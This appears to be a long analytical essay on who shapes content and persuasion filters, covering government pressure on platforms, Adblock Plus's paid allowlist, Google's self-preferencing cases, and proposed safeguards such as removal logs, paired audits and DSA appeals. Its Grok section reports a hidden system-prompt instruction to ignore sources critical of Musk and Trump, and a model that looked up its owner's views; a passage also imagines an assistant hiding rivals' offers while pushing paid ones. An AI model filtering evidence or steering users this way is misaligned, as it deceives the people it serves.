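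The evidence on the government's role is mixed. Facebook announced the wider rules before White House officials began communicating with the company, as the Supreme Court later stressed. But two years later, the Wall Street Journal published internal emails from July 2021 in which a senior Facebook executive asked why the company had removed the claim instead of labelling or demoting it. A colleague answered that the company had been under pressure from the administration and others to do more, and should not have removed the claim. Both accounts may be true, because a company can respond to the political mood before any official contacts it about a particular rule.

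### What Murthy and the settlement left open

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the federal government, alleging that officials had coerced platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court (2024) ruled 6–3 that none of them had standing, because none had shown a sufficient link between the officials' conduct and a likely future injury to themselves. The majority did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms.

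The justices' main objection to the plaintiffs' account of past censorship was that the lower courts had not established what caused any particular removal. The justices accepted that the government had played a role in at least some of the platforms' choices. But the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had repeatedly told the White House that posts it flagged did not break their rules, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Supreme Court Sees Through The Nonsense, Rejects Lower Courts’ Rulings*.

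Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought that one plaintiff had more than enough evidence. He warned that the ruling left a successful campaign of coercion as "an attractive model for future officials", according to ABA Journal's *5th Circuit 'glossed over complexities,' Supreme Court says*. His concern applies more strongly to filters, because the plaintiffs in *Murthy* knew that platforms had removed their posts, while a sender may not know that a filter has blocked an email.

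The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. The agreement, quoted in the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, bars the Surgeon General and the federal disease control and cybersecurity agencies from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. They also may not direct or veto the companies' content decisions. They can still share information and tell a company that a post is wrong.

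The agreement lasts ten years and covers five platforms, but it protects only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states, according to Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*. The restrictions do not apply to the White House or the FTC. The settlement also did not resolve whether officials had broken the law in 2021. By the time of the settlement, the government, which was responsible for defending those officials, shared the plaintiffs' view of them.

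In April, federal judge Jorge Alonso issued a preliminary ruling that Trump administration officials had probably used coercion themselves, in violation of the First Amendment. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) describes the case, *Rosado v. Bondi*. Former attorney general Pamela Bondi and former homeland security secretary Kristi Noem had got Facebook to remove a discussion group and Apple to remove an app, both of which shared information about the public activities of immigration officers. Bondi had made herself easier to sue by publicly crediting her department's outreach for the Facebook group's removal, which gave the plaintiffs the kind of causal link that was missing in *Murthy*.

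### Telling persuasion from coercion

Banning all contact between officials and filter operators would make filters worse. Police often learn about a new scam before an operator does, and election officials know when a message gives the wrong polling date. Officials may also have good reason to criticise an operator in public if, for instance, its filter keeps blocking flood warnings. An operator that changes its rules because an official showed it good evidence has been persuaded in the ordinary way.

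The legal test of how a reasonable person would understand an official's words is a start, but facts about the operator's response would also help.

| Evidence | Suggests persuasion | Suggests coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Officials supplied facts the operator could check | Officials said only what they wanted |
| Other business | Officials discussed only the messages | Officials also raised a merger, licence or open case |
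| Refusals | The operator refused some requests, and nothing happened | A refusal led to an inspection or a lost contract |
| Timing | The operator changed its rules after new evidence appeared | The operator changed its rules after a threat, with no new evidence |
| Comparable companies | Companies outside the officials' power made the same change | Only companies within their power made it |

The alleged deal with Lloyd's fails the second test badly, because Vullo linked gun groups to violations that had nothing to do with them. The record in *Murthy* favours the government on refusals, because platforms turned down several requests. It would favour the government more if someone had confirmed that those platforms suffered no consequences later.

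The timing of a rule change can be misleading evidence of government pressure. An operator may change a rule before anyone contacts it because it expects trouble, as Facebook may have done in 2021. It may also change a rule soon after a threat for reasons of its own, as Google may have done with the blocklist. Comparing the operator with other companies can help. If a small foreign mail service with nothing to fear from the FTC dropped the same blocklist in the same month, the reason was probably a problem with the list.

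Outsiders would need copies of officials' requests, a dated history of the filter's rules, and a record of which messages each rule change blocked to apply these tests to a filter. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* uncovered more than 20,000 pages of documents, by the Louisiana attorney general's count, but still could not convince the majority that officials had caused particular removals.

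## How commercial interests can bend a filter

A company can bend its own filter without pressure from officials. It can charge senders to get through, hold back its competitors' messages, exempt its own advertising from the rules, or favour its owner's beliefs. An aligned filter will apply these policies like any others.

### Selling passage through an ad blocker

Adblock Plus, a free browser extension from the German company Eyeo, removes advertisements from web pages. Since 2011 it has let some through by default under a programme called Acceptable Ads. By 2016 more than 100 million people used the extension, according to Meyer's *Why the Big Enemy of Online Ads Is Launching Its Own Ad* (2016).

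To join, a site applies to Eyeo, which compares its ads with published criteria. Broadly, an ad must not interrupt the main text, must be clearly labelled and must fill only a limited part of the screen. Once the site has fixed any ads that fail, Eyeo adds the site to an allowed list that overrides the extension's blocking rules.

Adblock Plus said on its blog that it charges only participants who gain more than 10 million extra ad impressions a month from being on the list (an impression is one showing of one ad). If 5% of a site's visitors block ads, the site needs 200 million impressions a month to reach that threshold. By the company's count at the time, 90% of participants paid nothing. The Next Web (2015) reported that the rest paid 30% of the revenue they gained.

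Suppose a newspaper would regain 20 million impressions a month, worth $2 per thousand, or $40,000 in total. Eyeo would take $12,000 and the newspaper would keep $28,000. The newspaper has good reason to sign even if it resents paying a company whose product cost it the $40,000. John Whittingdale, a former British culture secretary, called the arrangement a "protection racket", according to Digiday.

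Eyeo defends the system by saying that everybody can see how it works. According to BetaNews' *Adblock Plus updates Acceptable Ads and reveals how it makes money*, Eyeo published its payment rules alongside the criteria, and sites that pay must still meet those criteria. Users who want no ads can untick a box. Eyeo also collects the fees for a second extension, AdBlock. According to AdBlock's *Acceptable Ads FAQ*, the money funds development of the blocker, which is free to users.

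This defence is stronger than the insult suggests. Anyone can measure an ad and check it against the criteria, and users can see what Eyeo has let through. But the fee gives the company a reason to prefer looser rules, because it earns nothing from the ads it blocks and 30% of the revenue from many of those it allows. Eyeo reduced this conflict in 2017 by handing the criteria to an independent committee. However, it kept the default setting, which probably affects its income more than the exact size of a permitted banner. Researchers at Penn State University found in 2015 that the allowed list took effect on 59% of the 5,000 most popular websites.

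German publishers sued Eyeo several times. In Axel Springer's case, an appeal court in Cologne held in 2016 that blocking ads was lawful but that charging to unblock them was an unlawfully aggressive practice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the ruling on charging in April 2018. It reasoned that users, not Eyeo, decide whether to block ads, and that publishers can defend themselves by shutting out visitors who use a blocker, as Springer's newspaper *Bild* already did. It also found that Eyeo had not used its position to stop companies from making an informed decision about whether to pay.

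The 2018 ruling concerned unfair competition, and Eyeo has had less success under other laws. In 2019 the same court sent back a separate antitrust case because the lower court had been too quick to rule out that Eyeo dominated the market for access to its own users. In 2025 it sent back Springer's claim that ad blockers infringe copyright by altering a website's code.

The 2018 reasoning would apply poorly to a persuasion filter. A website can detect an ad blocker and refuse to load, but a charity whose emails are filtered out doesn't know which supporters use the filter, and it could hardly punish them for it. The criteria would also be harder to check. If a charity paid a fee and its appeals then started to arrive, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had toned down its photographs or the operator had become more tolerant of them.

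### Foundem and Google's own shopping service

Shivaun and Adam Raff launched Foundem, a British price-comparison site, in June 2006. One of Google's automatic spam filters demoted it almost at once, so people searching for "price comparison" had to look far down the results to find it. The Raffs assumed the filter had made a mistake. They told the BBC, in *The couple who took on Google and cost the tech giant £2bn*, that they asked Google many times to lift the penalty, and that it was still in place more than two years later. In December 2008 a television programme, *The Gadget Show*, named Foundem the best price-comparison site in the country. The Raffs wrote to Google again and say they were brushed off.

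The first demotion may well have been an honest false positive. Adam Raff himself says that Google was not a serious competitor in online shopping at the time. Google also had a respectable reason to rank such sites low, since many consist mainly of links and text copied from shops. But as Google built up its own comparison service, it had less and less to gain from correcting the error. An operator can harm a rival without writing a hostile rule, just by being slow to answer its appeals.

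Foundem complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, in November 2009. According to *Judgment (Admissibility Application)* (2026), by Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, this and other complaints partly led to the investigation that the Commission opened a year later. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.4 billion. It found that Google placed its own shopping results at or near the top of the page, in boxes with pictures, while its ranking algorithms demoted rival comparison services but did not apply to its own. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page.

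That exemption is the strongest evidence in the case because it shows that Google treated its own service differently. If Google had applied the same algorithms to itself and its service had still come first, the unequal outcome would have proved little, as with the campaign emails. Even so, regulators reached different conclusions. The American FTC had closed its investigation of similar complaints about search bias in 2013 without finding a violation.

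Europe's top court rejected Google's final appeal in September 2024, almost eight years after Foundem closed. Google told the BBC that the judgment covered only how it showed product results from 2008 to 2017, and that its 2017 changes had sent billions of clicks to more than 800 comparison services. The Raffs are suing for damages alongside three other comparison services, and the tribunal listed the first trial for 22 June 2026, twenty years after Foundem launched.

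The dispute over Google's treatment of its own services has continued under a newer law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than those of others. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for doing so, and another €430 million over its app store (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) lists the services Google favoured, which include shopping, flights, hotels, translation, sports results and games.

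Google changed its European results page on 8 September. A specialised search engine now appears at the top, followed by two more in less detail, and then a row of hotels, airlines and restaurants without live prices. A Google official called this the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's history. The change may have made search worse for many people, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that all the figures behind that claim come from Google. Google lost the case, and only Google has the data to show how the remedy affects users.

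### Google's spam rule and the news publishers

The Commission's other recent case against Google concerned a rule that much more plausibly protects users. Google's ranking systems give a page credit for the reputation of the whole site it appears on. A payday loan seller can exploit this by paying a university or newspaper to host its page. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) cites one practitioner who put the price of such a placement at $600 to more than $2,000. Google calls the practice site reputation abuse and banned it in March 2024.

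The rule bans outside content only when a site publishes it mainly to exploit the site's own ranking. Human reviewers look at the pages' quality, their named authors, and whether near-identical pages appear on other sites. If they find a violation, they take a "manual action", which demotes only the offending section. Google notifies the owner, who can ask for a review. When enforcement began in May 2024, the coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking.

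Publishers lost an ordinary source of income. ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the Commission that the rule unfairly penalised legitimate websites (Profit, *German media group accuses Google of unfair search ranking penalties*, 2025). On 13 November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation under the DMA. It said it had found "indications" that Google was demoting news sites that carried promotional content from partners, and it aimed to finish within 12 months (Jones, *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results*, 2025). Google risked a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

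Google replied the same day, in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, that the investigation was "misguided" and "without merit". It said that readers who trust a newspaper may not realise they are dealing with a scammer, and that smaller websites supported the policy because it stopped others from paying to rank above them. It also said that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied.

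Newspapers want to keep selling the use of their reputation. Google sells ads on its results page, and a lender that can no longer rent a newspaper's ranking may buy an ad from Google instead. That doesn't show that Google wrote the rule to sell more ads. The complaint about spam was real, and Google labels its ads, whereas a rented page benefits from looking like the newspaper's own work. Still, the rule could serve users and Google's revenue at once, and in such cases evidence of motive helps little. Knowing how many of the demoted sections misled anybody would be more useful.

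Google offered to change its site reputation abuse policy in the spring of 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026). It announced the outcome on 28 August in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since 30 August, manual actions under the policy have not affected search results for people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the section of a site in question as separate from its host site, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits. Some site owners can also take a dispute to mediation after asking for a review.

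A Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor what replaced it, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The Commission has not imposed a fine, but it apparently has not formally closed the case either.

"Repeal" overstates the change. Rijo (2026) observes in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that a coupon page that ranked well only because of the newspaper around it will fall once Google separates the two, and may end up about where a demotion would have put it. Google has not said when it will separate them or what an owner would see while it happens. Publishers may therefore have exchanged a penalty they could date and contest for a gradual loss of traffic that is harder to attribute to anyone. The new arrangement does let researchers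 compare how much spam the same search returns in Frankfurt and in Boston.

### Assistants that screen advertising and carry their own

A search page shows ads next to its results, and the user can at least compare the two. An assistant that reads the user's mail and recommends what to buy can remove other companies' sales pitches and make its own in the same friendly voice it uses for everything else.

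Suppose a hotel emails a user that only three rooms are left, and the assistant's filter hides the message as false urgency. Later the user asks for somewhere to stay, and the assistant recommends a hotel that pays the assistant's operator, adding that it tends to sell out quickly. The filter doesn't catch this because its rules cover only incoming messages. The more outside advertising the filter blocks, the more the operator can charge hotels, because they have fewer other ways to reach the user. Eyeo moved in this direction in 2016, when it launched a platform for selling ads that its blocker would let through.

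The companies that run the large assistants are acquiring this conflict of interest. Google has placed ads in its AI-generated search answers since 2024. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT says. Meta, whose Muse agent gained millions of users this autumn, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising.

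OpenAI's promise addresses the most worrying version of the problem, an advertisement inside the advice itself. In the experiments on commercial persuasion, most people missed such advertising even when it was labelled. Users have a better chance of noticing an ad in a separate box below the answer. But researchers had instructed the chatbots in those experiments to sell, so the results show what an operator could do, not what current products do. The experiments also left open what happens when the same assistant screens out competing offers, so that a user never sees the cheaper hotel and can't discover the steering by comparing prices.

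On the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan proposes "assistant neutrality" as one remedy. She argues that rules on fair search become much less effective once an assistant's answer appears above the links, or once a phone button opens one company's assistant before the user has compared any. What people see then depends on which assistant answers first and how it composes its answer and credits its sources.

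Srinivasan proposes four duties. Phone makers and browsers could still choose a default assistant, but they could not reserve the assistant button for it, and users could reassign the button with a simple setting. Assistants would have to disclose the sources behind an answer, with links where feasible. Competitors could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair terms. Independent overseers would publish a few figures, such as how often answers credit their sources. In the United States, she would base these duties on the FTC's existing power over unfair methods of competition. She deliberately leaves out any rule on how an assistant ranks options, so regulators would not have to decide, for example, which hotel should come first.

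That restraint makes the proposal easier to enforce, and making it easy to change assistants would help anyone who distrusts their current one. But a duty to name sources doesn't address the main problem with a filter, because users would learn what went into an answer but not what the assistant kept out. An assistant could credit every source for its hotel recommendation and still have hidden a rival hotel's email.

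A further duty could require the operator to put its own recommendations, and those of its advertisers, through the same filter it applies to everyone else's. This is technically feasible, since the AI Watchdog prototype used a separate model to screen a chatbot's own replies. It would also address the Commission's objection in Google Shopping that the operator had exempted itself. But an operator could still define manipulation in a way that fits its competitors' style of advertising better than its own.

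### The instruction to protect Elon Musk

An owner may also want a filter to do things that bring in no money. Grok, the chatbot of xAI, a company Elon Musk founded, answers questions partly by searching the web and posts on X, which Musk also controls. In February 2025, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X. The reasoning Grok displayed before answering referred to an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The instruction was in the system prompt, the text a company gives its model before every conversation.

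Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who then led its engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee who had recently come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He also said that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk was not involved. He presented the episode as proof that letting people see the prompt works.

The instruction removed evidence on one side of a question, like the filter in the policy example, but did not tell Grok to praise anybody. If the policy filter had removed all six critical reports and kept the four favourable ones, a reader unaware of the filter would have put the chance of harm at about 16%, not 69%. A single sentence was enough to filter the evidence for every Grok user who asked about the subject.

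Babuschkin's account is plausible, because the wording was crude and xAI dropped it quickly, but outsiders could not check it. Even if the account is entirely true, it is only partly reassuring, because it means an employee guessed what would suit the owner and could change the rules for everybody without a second person's approval. Staff at any company with a famous and outspoken owner may make similar guesses, and most will choose less conspicuous wording.

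Later events support this worry. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, promised stricter review of such changes and started publishing its prompts. Two months later, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. No published instruction called for this. xAI explained that the model could identify the company that had made it and, when asked for its opinion, looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt to discourage this. Publishing the prompt would have exposed the February instruction, but not a behaviour that came from the model's training.

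### When reputation and switching protect users

Operators often answer concerns of this kind by saying that a company caught abusing its users' trust would lose them. Whether this deters a company depends on how likely people are to find out and how many of them would then leave. Let G be what the company gains by bending its filter, q the chance that users find out, s the share who would leave if they did, and V the value of all its users to the company. Bending the filter pays if

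G > q × s × V

Suppose the users are worth $1 billion and bending the filter would bring in $20 million.

| | Chance users find out | Share who then leave | Expected loss | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stand-alone blocker lets paid ads through | 90% | 10% | $90 million | No |
| A stand-alone filter quietly hides a rival | 5% | 10% | $5 million | Yes |
| A filter bundled with a personal agent lets paid ads through | 90% | 1% | $9 million | Yes |

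So easy switching does little good if nobody notices the abuse, and exposure does little good if leaving is hard.

Ad blocking is close to the best case for competition between filters. Users see every ad that gets through, the alternatives are free, and installing one takes a minute. Because the code of Adblock Plus is open, a critic could copy it, remove the allowed list and release the result as Adblock Edge. uBlock Origin later became popular without such a list. Adblock Plus still kept its 100 million users, perhaps because most of them didn't mind a few modest ads or never looked at the settings. Eyeo had to offer terms that most people would tolerate, which is about as much as we can expect competition to achieve.

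Foundem's case shows how the same protection fails. Other search engines ranked the site normally, so anyone could have discovered the demotion by running the same search on Google and another engine. But people had no reason to look for a site they had never heard of, and as Shivaun Raff told the BBC, "everyone's using Google". Foundem itself noticed, but a sender can't switch its customers to a different filter. The Raffs also suspected that other companies kept quiet because they depended on Google for their traffic.

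A company's concern for its reputation protects users only against things they dislike. Some of Grok's users presumably share Musk's opinions and would not leave over a filter that favoured those opinions. People may also accept a bias against a company they have never dealt with in return for a free product. In both cases the users are content, and the harm falls on the senders or the wider public.

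A clear public promise can make reputation a stronger check on a company, because it gives journalists and competitors something definite to verify. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising and ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots for slipping sales pitches into personal advice. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost Google or Meta, because Anthropic earns its money mainly from subscriptions and business customers. But a single sponsored answer would visibly break the promise, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to publicise a screenshot of it. It would be much harder to hold a company to a promise never to hide a competitor's message, because users who never received the message would have no evidence to share.

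## What can limit an operator's power

Some safeguards show users what a filter has hidden, while others reduce the harm a bad rule can do or make it easier to stop using the filter. Each is worth having only if it stops a particular abuse, works in practice and helps users more than it burdens them.

### Warnings in place of blocks

A filter that only warns about messages can't hide any. The newspaper's report on the bank would still reach readers, perhaps with a note that its wording may be meant to provoke anger, and they could judge both the note and the report.

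Warnings work fairly well. The alert in AI Watchdog made people less likely to follow manipulative suggestions. On X, volunteers add explanatory notes to misleading posts through the Community Notes programme. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites studies in which these notes reduced resharing by 45% to 62%.

People who saw the AI Watchdog alert still followed more than half of the suggestions, which is far too many if the suggestion is to type a password into a fake bank page. Blocking makes sense for such scams, because one mistake can empty an account. With a political appeal, a wrongful block does more harm and a missed manipulation usually does less, so a label is the better choice.

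An operator could still label one party's appeals and leave the other's alone. Labels on senders are riskier than labels on messages. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* includes "reliability tracking", in which people or organisations with bad records would carry health warnings. This would reward honesty if the records were accurate, but a newspaper rated unreliable by mistake would carry the warning on every report, much as if it were on a blocklist.

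Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has tried a mild form of hiding. In October 2025 it began to identify replies that were toxic, spammy, off-topic or in bad faith. Readers have to click once more to see such replies from people they don't follow. Bluesky (2026) says in its *2025 Transparency Report* that daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79%. People don't report replies they don't see, so the drop doesn't show that Bluesky hid the right ones. But readers can still open any that it hid by mistake.

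### A record of what the filter removed

A filter that blocks or hides messages can keep a log for the user. Each entry would show the sender, the time and the rule that applied, with a button to restore the message. In the policy example, a reader who knew the removal rule and the number of missing reports reached the same belief as one who had read everything.

Most people won't read the log. The students in Chen and Yang's study knew that the state censored their internet, and they still rarely looked for what was missing. But a few readers can be enough. If a filter wrongly hides a report from a million people and one in a thousand checks the log, a thousand people can ask why, and some of them may tell the newspaper. A weekly summary, such as "39 suspected scams and 2 political messages removed", would help those who don't read the log.

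The restore button is much more useful if the filter learns from it, and Gmail's filter did so far more than Outlook's. The main danger is that fraudsters will talk victims into pressing it. An operator could delay the release of suspected scams by an hour and restore everything else immediately. The log also contains private mail, so it should stay on the user's device or expire after a few weeks.

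Senders need a notice too. Bluesky's treatment of user-compiled lists of accounts is a good model. Since April 2025, Bluesky has hidden reported lists with abusive titles or descriptions from everyone but their creators, and restored them on appeal if the creators change the wording. Its moderators used to take such lists down, and the creators felt they had lost all their work.

A notice would also tell a fraudster that a message had failed, though a fraudster can already see what gets through by opening an account with the same filter. The operator can make notices less useful to fraudsters by naming the rule but not the score, and by notifying only senders who have authenticated their mail.

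### Separate switches for fraud and opinion

If a filter has only one switch, users who dislike its political rules can escape them only by giving up protection from fraud, and many would rather put up with the rules. Separate switches let users reject the political rules and keep the fraud protection. They also slow mission creep, because an operator that wants to screen opinion must do it under a setting that users can see and turn off.

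Bluesky gives its users even finer control. For most kinds of label, such as "rude" or "spam", they can choose to hide the post, show a warning or ignore the label. These choices are private, so outsiders can't tell how many people make them. Google has paid billions to be the default search engine, which suggests that few people change settings. A switch for filtering opinion would therefore protect most users only if it were off by default.

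The operator also decides which switch controls a borderline rule. In the earlier example, the rule against urging people to withdraw their savings grew out of a fraud rule, and the operator could leave it under the fraud switch. A narrow public definition of a fraud rule would help. It might include only rules that target senders who lie about who they are or use deception to obtain money or passwords.

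### Published rules and change logs

When an operator publishes its rules, other people can object to the bad ones. A dated log of changes also lets them compare each change with what officials or advertisers wanted at the time.

X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes, so Laprevotte, at Harvard, could use 857,256 notes to test a different way of selecting them. Meta's version is closed. When Meta asked its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, about expanding the programme to other countries, it gave the Board only high-level figures, in confidence, according to the Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*.

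Openness also helps persuaders adapt. This is harmful when the persuaders are fraudsters, so operators have good reason to keep the signals they use to detect fraud secret. But it can be useful when the persuasion is lawful. If a charity learns that the filter flags false deadlines and stops using them, the rule has worked. A rule that relies on surface features fails because the charity can keep the false deadline and just avoid the word "midnight".

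### How a paired audit works

An auditor can test a filter with matched messages from two political camps to measure how often it makes mistakes and whose messages those mistakes affect. Published rules don't provide this information.

An auditor collects legitimate messages from one camp and, for each, writes a counterpart that argues for the other camp with the same tactics, tone and length. Readers from both camps check that each counterpart is as honest as the original. The auditor then sends every message through the filter, from senders with similar histories, and counts how many the filter blocks from each camp.

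Suppose the filter really blocks 2% of one camp's legitimate messages and 4% of the other's, the same rates as in the airport example. The number of messages the auditor needs from each camp is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. The result is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 messages per camp. The auditor would expect the filter to block about 23 messages from one camp and 46 from the other. With only 100 messages per camp, the expected numbers would be 2 and 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

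| False positive rates to tell apart | Messages needed per camp |
|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.43% and 1% (the airport filter at its higher threshold) | 3,400 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 13,800 |

The formula treats the two groups of messages as unrelated. If the filter tends to give twins the same verdict, the auditor can compare verdicts within each pair and needs fewer messages, about 390 pairs in the best case.

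An audit with twins detects unequal treatment but not unequal outcomes. The airport filter would pass this audit, because it blocked more of the opponents' mail only because that mail mentioned deadlines more often, and twins mention them equally often. To find unequal outcomes, the auditor needs a random sample of the messages each camp actually sends, and people from both camps have to agree on which ones are legitimate. The sample size formula is the same.

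An auditor can use the same messages to check the removal log, which an operator might falsify. In an audit of 2,280 messages, the filter would block about 68. If the log omitted one removal in twenty, there would be a 97% chance that it omitted at least one of those 68.

Such an audit is easy to run on a filter that judges only the text. It is harder if the filter relies on senders' histories, because each test sender then needs a realistic record. An operator that recognised the test accounts could also treat them more leniently, so auditors should use the inboxes of ordinary users who volunteer.

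### An outside audit of Bluesky

Bluesky publishes a record of the labels it applies, so outsiders can check its moderation without its help. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected Bluesky's labels on 10.6 million posts from 2025. They judged 1,000 of the labelled posts themselves and agreed with Bluesky on 83.7%. In another 1,000 posts chosen at random, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as Bluesky had labelled.

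Bluesky labels only about one post in a hundred, so the 4.5 figure comes from a small number of posts and is imprecise. The researchers measured overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether one political camp fares worse. But anyone who doubts their figures can check them against the same public record, which nobody could do with Gmail's filter.

In the record, Bluesky's median delay in applying a label was 7.1 seconds for pornography and 8.4 days for rudeness, which suggests that software handles the clear cases and people handle many of the subtle ones. Manipulation is probably more like rudeness, so an operator would have to choose between careful labels that arrive too late and fast ones that are often wrong.

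### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Early in the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that automated moderation should be highly transparent and easy to appeal (York and McSherry, 2026, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*). The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since made much of this a legal duty.

A platform that removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends an account, must give reasons and tell the user how to challenge the decision. The user can appeal to the platform, go to court, or take the case to an independent dispute body for free or for a small fee. The platform pays for the dispute procedure. It must deal with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

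Appeals to platforms have corrected many mistakes. In two years, platforms reversed almost 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, or 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The error rate for all removals may be different, since people mostly appeal decisions they think are mistaken. The Commission also found that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, not the law. A right to challenge only decisions made on legal grounds would therefore cover about 1% of them.

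The dispute bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, the latest full year reported, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Most were about Facebook and Instagram. In 72% of the decisions, the platform never sent the disputed content, so the Centre found for the user by default. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

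Even fraud, which should be one of the easier categories to judge, produced errors in both directions. The Centre overturned 19 of 33 decisions to remove posts as fraud or scams, and 36 of 45 decisions to leave reported ones up. The numbers are small and cover only disputed cases, but they are a reason to doubt any operator who says its fraud rules never affect honest messages.

A decision in a user's favour often changes nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok followed the recommendations of the dispute body User Rights in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in stronger enforcement. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case, which is far too long for a message about a vote next week.

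The DSA also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database without undue delay. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million of these records, submitted by eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Every platform had problems with formatting, lateness, consistency or completeness. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days. The Commission has punished some failures of openness. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because barriers in its advertising archive hindered outside scrutiny, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

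These rights belong mainly to people who post on a platform. A persuasion filter that screens incoming mail doesn't host the charity's appeal, so the charity would probably have no right to reasons or to an outside review. Lawmakers would have to extend the DSA's protections to senders who have no account with the operator.

### Middleware and the choice of a filter

Appeals leave the operator in charge of its rules. In 2020 a Stanford working group under the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed giving some of this power to other companies. These companies would make "middleware", software that adds an editorial layer between a large platform and its users. Fukuyama said big private companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what to amplify or suppress, as Stanford HAI reported.

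*Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) updated the idea so that users could combine several services, such as fact-checking from one and a news feed from another. If those services make their own judgements, middleware limits what any one operator can hide and, as Besley and Prat's model suggests, can make it more expensive for a government to keep them silent. But Hogg and colleagues warn that middleware depends on platforms letting outside services in and that more companies would handle users' private data. It also needs a business model that doesn't recreate the platforms' bad incentives.

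Critics argued that middleware would not reduce toxic content and might increase it. Fukuyama (2021) replied to them in *The Future of Platform Power*. His group's stated purpose was to reduce platforms' power over political speech. Both sides may be right, because middleware could spread power more widely without reducing toxic content.

Middleware may also divide people into closed groups. If each party's supporters use their own party's filter, people whose filter removes a report will mostly know others who didn't see it either. A removal log would help a little by showing people how much of the other side's material their filter had removed.

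### Labelling services on Bluesky

Bluesky has the closest thing to working middleware. A labelling service reads the network's public stream of posts and publishes labels for some of them. Users choose which services their app collects labels from, and the app applies their settings for each label. Outsiders have been able to run these services since March 2024, and 62 accounts had registered as labelling services by 1 May that year, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024).

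Bluesky's own labeling service is built into its app, and users can only add other services on top of it, as the company explained when it opened the system. Someone who objects to the company's labels has to use a different app on the same network. They would keep their contacts, which makes leaving easier than on most networks, but everyone who signs up starts with the company's service.

Bluesky also runs labelling services for particular countries to comply with national demands, and users who connect from those countries can't change the settings. These labels are public too, so Singh and colleagues could count them. The Turkish service had hidden 25 accounts and 6 posts, and the German one 2 accounts and 66 posts. Public labels don't prevent government pressure, but they make a sudden increase hard to conceal.

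Small operators may filter worse than large ones. The best evidence comes from Bluesky's custom feeds, which let outsiders decide how to select and rank posts. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 26 people who build feeds or feed-building tools. Feed creators were unpaid hobbyists who got little feedback and lacked Bluesky's detailed data on users' behaviour. Most feeds simply match keywords. Outside tools such as SkyFeed hosted 85% of feeds in 2024, so many feeds that look independent probably rely on the same few suppliers.

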